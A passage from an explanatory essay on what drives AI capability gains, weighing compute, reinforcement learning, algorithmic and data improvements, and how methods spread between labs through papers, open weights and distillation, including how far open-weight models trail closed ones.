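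The importance of compute depends partly on the test. MMLU-Pro requires a lot of factual knowledge, which larger models store better. When Mertens and colleagues used mathematics problems instead, compute's share at the frontier was 73 to 75%, and shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute. The efficiency gap between models from the same company grew from 41 times to 186 times.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

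Since late 2024, companies have increasingly built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute the models used while answering. With these models included, compute explained less of the performance at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

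Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He started with two charts OpenAI had published of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, for o1, its first reasoning model. Giving o1 roughly a hundred times more compute to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%, but a similar increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

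At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, a 10,000-fold increase similarly raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times as much pre-training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many powers of ten as thinking for the same gain, so matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take six powers of ten, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

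At first, labs could improve models through reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they had done so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. But in July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains requiring little extra compute were nearly over, and that companies would have to rely more on letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

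*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay on how quickly models are learning to do longer tasks, similarly predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

The slowdown hasn't shown up yet in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to the November 2026 update. Ord's estimate also relied heavily on two OpenAI models and one mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts. Labs may have found better ways to do reinforcement learning since then. But the index doesn't refute him, because models can also improve by thinking for longer, as he expected them to.

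Reasoning models show that the best model isn't always the one with the most training compute. An analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary. Another Epoch AI analysis found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer.

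It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from a new idea and how much from extra compute. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more compute to answer questions, and having them write out their reasoning, all within a few months. Progress sped up around that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a coding test in which models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit a working program. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits.

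### What drove the gains of 2026?

METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, measured by benchmark scores. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

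METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed evidence from the public version because it could speed up other AI developers. If so, Anthropic believes it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack, which fits the view that private knowledge contributes to performance better than the view that only compute matters.

METR's finding is about why progress became faster, and compute could still be responsible for much of the progress itself. If growth in training compute had produced all of Anthropic's earlier progress and still added the same amount each year, it would now account for just over half of the total (1/1.9, or 53%). If it had produced only half of the earlier progress, it would now account for about a quarter.

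In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

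Under that explanation, each company gets one lasting increase in speed from adopting reasoning models. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because its researchers use coding agents too. Epoch AI's index shows no second acceleration at the frontier so far, but it covers only released models. METR's estimate included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

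## Does algorithmic progress come from many small ideas or a few large ones?

If better methods come from hundreds of small improvements, uncoordinated groups can each contribute a few, and no single group matters much. If they come from rare large ideas that improve results only in big training runs, progress depends more on who can find those ideas and afford to test them.

Compute-efficiency gains multiply, so ten improvements of 26% each would cut the compute needed for a given score to a tenth if they don't overlap. Researchers therefore usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If one idea gives a tenfold gain and a second raises the total to a hundredfold, each gets half the credit.

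### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of total algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of DeepMind's 2022 scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for a little more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

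At that pace, better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues called this figure a naive extrapolation because they had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They also warned that some improvements might help only large models. They still attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale. Mertens and colleagues later also found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

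The method reveals little about which ideas produced the gain, but Ho and colleagues separately estimated the transformer's contribution at 7.2-fold (range 3.3 to 45.7), about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other four-fifths would come from everything else, which makes progress look like a steady accumulation of smaller ideas.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the calculation assumes all labs in a given year have equally good methods. A lab with better methods might release a leading model after training it on less data. Models trained on little data would then look surprisingly good, so the calculation would underestimate how much extra data helps. It would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and so to better methods. If the labs with the most data also have the best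 methods, the calculation would instead underestimate the contribution of better methods.

Whitfill found some evidence that the estimate is too high. The exponent that describes how much extra data helps is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but only about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' results. If the problem he describes caused this entire difference, the true rate of progress would be about one-ninth of the estimate, and the gain over the whole period would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

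In a later review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. There is also too little data to show whether large models gain more than small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from different tests on a common scale, reports that there were too few suitable models to check this.

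### Testing the ideas one at a time

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

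| Improvement | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| A newer formula for how strongly each unit responds (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A better way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the connections (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

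The gains were also smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that lacked four newer components, including rotary encoding and SwiGLU. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

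When separate groups each publish a small improvement, two of the changes can each help on their own, but a lab that adopts both may gain little more than it would from one, so somebody has to test the combinations.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and found that the transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. At the measured slopes, this advantage slightly more than doubles each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. The retro transformer had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the smaller changes seem to help about equally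 at every size.

The other scale-dependent innovation Gundlach and colleagues studied was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. They derived a formula for the gain, which is practically zero for a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

They used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to represent a notable model of 2023 and extended all their results to that size.

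| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other improvements they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (parts are rounded) | 3,360 | 100% |

On these figures, two ideas account for 88% of the 352-fold gain. But much of that gain came after the transformer was invented, as developers used it in larger and larger training runs. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years without new algorithms, as long as companies keep buying chips for larger runs.

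The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, the same kind of model as DeepSeek-V3. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who used only the first might expect improvements that aren't happening. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this kind of innovation as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past rates.

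Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements together might increase efficiency only about 20-fold for a small developer with a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that small developers could fall further behind if the largest companies also keep some of their innovations to themselves.

### How far can we trust the 3,360?

The total is much less certain than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues had little computing power, and they extrapolated their results over about five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. Over that range, a small error in the slopes becomes a large error in the total. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% but kept the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another way of redrawing the lines gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper had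 put the total at 6,930.

The total therefore doesn't confirm Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The two figures also cover different years, since the older one starts in 2014. The annual rates are easier to compare, at 2.1-fold for Gundlach and colleagues and 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues.

The conclusion that two ideas produced most of the gain is more robust, since it held in all these variations. LSTMs might have scaled better, though, if Gundlach and colleagues had been able to tune them more thoroughly. The conclusion also applies only to the improvements they included. They couldn't test small, unpublished tricks or measure what hundreds of them might add up to.

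Other evidence suggests that small ideas can add up to a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 700-fold by 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the move from LSTMs can't explain any of that reduction, and rebalancing data and model size does little for such a small model.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how this can happen. Its 82 steps each made training only a little over 4% faster on average, but together they produced the 33-fold speed-up. Some of the gain came from using the chips better, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. A trick that helps a small model reach one target may also be useless elsewhere. But contributors build on the current record, so they find out immediately whether an idea still helps when combined with the earlier ones. Nobody tells them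 what to work on, and they coordinate largely through the shared code.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks both sides of this debate overstate the importance of algorithms. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that benchmarks cover.

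Millidge notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI labs. The labs pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show how they would answer them. He compares this with the expert systems of the 1980s, except that the experts now supply examples instead of rules. His point also resembles Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton that human knowledge had only moved to another part of the process.

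He suggested testing the idea by training old and new kinds of model on old and new data. In September 2026, researchers published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They trained models using combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

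At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest raised it 3.7-fold. The researchers concluded that the two improvements were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if they were fully independent, upgrading both should have raised efficiency about 44-fold. The measured gain was about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), so the two seem to overlap substantially, as Gundlach and colleagues' components did.

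The researchers cautioned that their results may not hold for large models. A small model can't store much, so it benefits a lot from having low-quality text removed from its training data. A large model may do better with more text, even if the quality is lower. Many improvements to model design also keep long training runs on thousands of chips from breaking down, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure. The researchers also used only public data, mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages, and did not study synthetic text.

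Their results don't contradict Gundlach and colleagues', because the two groups measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and measured how well they predicted more of it. Better training data couldn't improve those results, although it could help a model answer questions. They also looked for estimates of data's effect in other people's work, and found that most older web collections were within about threefold of one another in efficiency. One of them, replying to readers of Millidge's essay, wrote that many specific changes had produced many specific abilities, and that these were hard to count in the same units.

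In his review for Epoch AI, Ho isn't sure that better data and scale-dependent innovations together explain the measured progress. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs. He leans towards attributing recent gains to better data, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

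If Millidge is right about data, recent progress consists largely of small contributions, such as a better filter or another thousand worked examples in chemistry. This work is easy to divide among many people, and a lab can add more whenever it finds a weakness. Competing labs are also likely to duplicate it, because several may pay experts to write much the same material.

### How much compute does it take to find a new idea?

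A large idea doesn't necessarily need a large experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s, a standard type of AI chip. A quarter needed very few operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed brief tests on thousands of chips.

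| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepMind's scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight chips, which fits Ilya Sutskever's claim that new ideas need little compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already visible in small models. The corrected scaling law took about 2,600 times as much compute. The larger experiments were justified because at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the right and wrong balance between model size and training data give almost the same result. OpenAI's researchers got that balance wrong in 2020 partly because their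 models were too small. Of the two ideas that matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' account, a university group could therefore have found the transformer, but probably only a large company could have found the corrected scaling law.

Discoveries are also becoming more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed very little compute, Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (range 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubles annually. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, and companies developed six of those seven.

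The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a typical discovery takes up a shrinking fraction of the leading labs' compute. Universities don't benefit from that growth. Academic researchers produced seven of the 36 innovations, including AdamW and FlashAttention, but only one of the innovations from 2024.

Barnett's figures understate the total cost of research because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work the researchers relied on, and most later tests on larger models. He also couldn't include innovations that closed labs have kept secret. The later tests may be the most important omission. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, although the same idea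 became very valuable once models were larger.

Barnett mainly wanted to know whether governments could slow AI by limiting compute, and concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think such limits might. They disagree less than it seems, because Barnett counts discoveries, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much efficiency people gain from them. Under a strict limit, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they would have missed most of the gain from making it bigger.

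Gundlach and colleagues think some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. If a small group found such an idea, a large lab would have little reason to spend millions of dollars on a method that had failed its first tests. The transformer avoided this problem because it worked well from the start, and its inventors worked at Google, which had plenty of chips to try it on larger models.

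## How do techniques spread between labs that do not coordinate?

Google published the transformer, so anyone could use it. The leading companies publish much less now, yet other developers still match most of their benchmark scores within a year. How much a rival learns depends on the source. A paper can explain a method, for example, while a high score shows only that some method worked.

### What each channel can carry

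Researchers can learn a new design, a formula or a set of training settings from a paper without meeting its authors. Papers usually leave out failed attempts and many small practical fixes, and a company can decide not to publish at all.

People who change employer take some of that missing knowledge with them. An engineer who has trained a large model remembers what went wrong and which promising ideas turned out to be useless. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They couldn't lawfully take OpenAI's code or data, and they had to raise money for chips before their experience was much use. Staff also tend to move to labs that pay more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but only $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves may therefore help the leading labs as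 much as their followers.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its exact design, because the parameters are useless without it. They can also adapt the model to new tasks, but they don't get the training data or the details of the training process unless the developer publishes those separately.

Distillation works even when a rival's model is closed. A developer sends the model many questions through the rival's public service, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model on them. The developer gets only text, so it learns nothing directly about the rival's design or training settings.

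DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it used its reasoning model, R1, to write about 800,000 training examples for smaller models. After training on these examples, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% even with the examples, so distillation works well only if the smaller model is large enough.

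Distillation seems to save less compute when a model has to be good at many things. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Shared benchmarks also spread techniques. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho described the "common task" method, drawing on an account by the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors get the same training examples and the same prediction task, and a referee scores their entries on test examples none of them has seen. DARPA's speech recognition tests worked this way. Liberman thought the method had made it possible to fund the field again, because sponsors no longer had to trust impressive demonstrations. The competitors also met to discuss their methods, so the losers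 could learn what the winners had done.

Labs today still publish benchmark scores but often no longer discuss the methods behind them. When a company announces a record without explaining how it was achieved, rivals learn only that it is possible.

Just knowing that something works can help people decide where to spend their time, though they still have to find out how to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information.

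### GPT-3: two years to an open copy

Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. By December, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. But the first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded.

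Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but did not know how useful a large language model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. For everyone else, the main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Most of the algorithms were public, and data cost far less than compute.

Waiting made it much cheaper for Meta to replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for the final training run and $49 million including experiments, while Meta spent about $1.7 million and $6 million. Meta had better chips and could use software that other groups had published for training large models. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

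The 23-month delay probably overstates how long the important ideas took to spread. Cottier counted a model as a replica only if it had the same design and performed within 2% of the original, and most companies had no reason to make an exact copy. Several had built similar models before Meta finished but had not released them. The delay better measures how long outsiders had to wait to study such a model directly.

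Outsiders also waited more than a year for an open-weight equivalent of GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning problems. The next big advance spread much faster.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, and it published the charts that Toby Ord later analysed, but not the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

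DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper explaining how it worked. The researchers had trained DeepSeek-V3 on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. This method, which DeepSeek calls GRPO, raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, a first version of the model, from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human examples of reasoning.

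The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried judging each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, and that neither had worked. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or the other. By reporting these failures, DeepSeek may have saved other groups months of work.

It is unclear how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it developed some of the method itself. Few of its staff could have brought OpenAI's secrets with them. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions.

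OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 might include text written by OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, the most useful thing DeepSeek learned from o1 may have been that large-scale reinforcement learning worked.

Once reasoning models were public, other researchers could copy them with very little additional training. Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published s1, an Alibaba model they had trained further on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. This training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. However, the 1,000 examples could only teach the model to use its existing knowledge differently. That knowledge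 came from Alibaba's earlier training on trillions of tokens.

### DeepSeek's designs in other companies' models

Developers have also openly reused DeepSeek's architecture. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, wrote in its 2025 report on Kimi K2 that the model's design was similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Both models save memory by using the same method to compress what they store about earlier text. Both are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. After running its own experiments, Moonshot increased the number of sub-networks from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the units that compare different parts of the text.

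In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced a way for a model to select the most relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every part with every other. A rival, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), adopted it for its large model GLM-5 within five months, in February 2026.

Moonshot took another important idea from a much smaller source. In late 2024, Keller Jordan and others developed Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's connections, while trying to set speed records in the NanoGPT contest. Moonshot published tests of Muon on larger models in February 2025, and later used a version of it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its researchers found that some numbers inside the model grew out of control at large scale, so they developed a correction and published that too.

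Large labs sometimes adopt ideas from small groups, as Moonshot did with Muon, but much work can remain after an idea has spread. Moonshot didn't have to discover Muon or DeepSeek's design, but it needed a lot of compute to find out how to combine them.

These cases involve companies that publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read the same reports, but outsiders can't tell which of DeepSeek's ideas they use. Published designs don't necessarily help followers catch up, because the leaders can also adopt a good idea and use it with more chips.

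### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of how quickly labs catch up compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with three months from 2023 to 2025.

Epoch AI measures each day's lag between open-weight and closed models by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the last date when no closed model scored higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

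The published lag is shorter than this method would give because Epoch AI allows for uncertainty. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of simulated comparisons with the closed one. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

A third answer comes from the difference in scores on a given day, which averaged 8 points. That is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress.

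Other groups have used different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models on computer hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a company's network, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a range of subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results from September and October. *How far behind are open models* (2026) combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

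| What was measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Several subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro only, April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Benchmarks with public questions, 2026 | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
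| Benchmarks with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |

The last two rows suggest that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train on published questions, sometimes by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap on real work is larger still, because private benchmarks also favour problems with answers that are easy to check, and developers train heavily on those.

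The lag also depends on which closed models people can test. Companies don't always release their best models, so a follower may be catching up with a model its rival has already replaced.

Some errors instead make open-weight models look weaker than they are. People who test models on private questions often run the open-weight ones through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models. These problems probably don't account for the whole difference between public and private tests, but they are a reason not to treat ten months as exact.

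A model can also lag only briefly behind its competitor and still be much less useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though it had nearly matched o1 on benchmarks. They think newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming jobs that have made Anthropic so much money.

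### Do rivals catch up by copying data?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel offers an explanation for the short lags. He gives most of the credit to more and better data, as Beren Millidge does, and doubts that models have learned to get much more out of each example. He sees reinforcement learning as another way of producing data. The developer uses compute to generate many attempts at a task, checks which succeed, and trains the model on those. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so Patel thinks companies also need the worked examples they buy from experts.

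A rival can get much of the benefit of a lab's training data by querying the finished model. It can't learn the training settings or small architectural improvements that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those secrets were responsible for most progress, so data must matter more.

The conclusion may well be right. It fits the experiment published in September 2026, in which newer data helped small models more than newer recipes did. But the short lags are weak evidence for it, because labs can also catch up without distillation. Moonshot learned about architecture from DeepSeek's papers and about training from a public contest. R1 fits Patel's argument especially poorly, since DeepSeek nearly matched o1 in four months without being able to see o1's reasoning.

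If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, they should be weakest where the leaders' models refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a possible example. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but British and American government testers found it much worse than the best American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32.2% on one test, compared with 76.2%, and never gained full control of the target, which the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

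The Decoder points out that Anthropic's public service blocks advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be scarce in any data copied from Claude. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. However, Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. CAISI also warns that its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is very uncertain because it relies on this one test. The lags in the table also don't show that followers are unusually far behind in hacking.

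It is disputed whether Moonshot distilled Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused it of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He gave the public no proof, according to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too short to train a leading model. That is probably true of a whole model, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a final stage of training, which would need far less data and time.

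### What makes copying harder

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top developers would publish less about language models, and they soon did. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had earlier waited four months to publish GPT-3 and DeepMind nine months to publish Gopher, and thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly.

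Companies also try to stop distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distill R1's reasoning. A company can close suspicious accounts or show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Google began doing in 2025. But a rival posing as a customer can still collect the model's answers.

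In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. It also argues that distillation doesn't explain everything Chinese labs have achieved, since they have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. A company could defend against distillation more effectively by keeping its best models private or offering them only to selected customers, but it would then earn less from them.

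Followers also need compute to use what they learn. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those two companies still used more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying had not spared them most of the cost of research. Epoch AI concludes that labs probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

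Mertens and colleagues similarly expect developers without growing access to compute to fall behind at the frontier, though better techniques help them make small, cheap models. A steady lag therefore doesn't prove that ideas spread easily. If followers bought chips at about the same rate as the leaders, they could stay a few months behind even if they learned fairly little from them. Epoch AI suspects that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much, which would explain why the gap in ability hasn't either. American companies are now building much larger data centres, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If the compute gap widens and the lag stays the same, that would be much better evidence that followers can keep up by copying.

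## Do groups working apart arrive at the same methods and similar models?

A lab can match a rival without copying it by finding the same methods independently. Sociologists of science have argued for a century that independent discovery is common, and that most discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. If that is true of AI, losing one lab would barely delay the rest, but if labs resemble each other mainly because they copy, losing the lab they copy from could delay the others by years.

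### How often do people make the same discovery twice?

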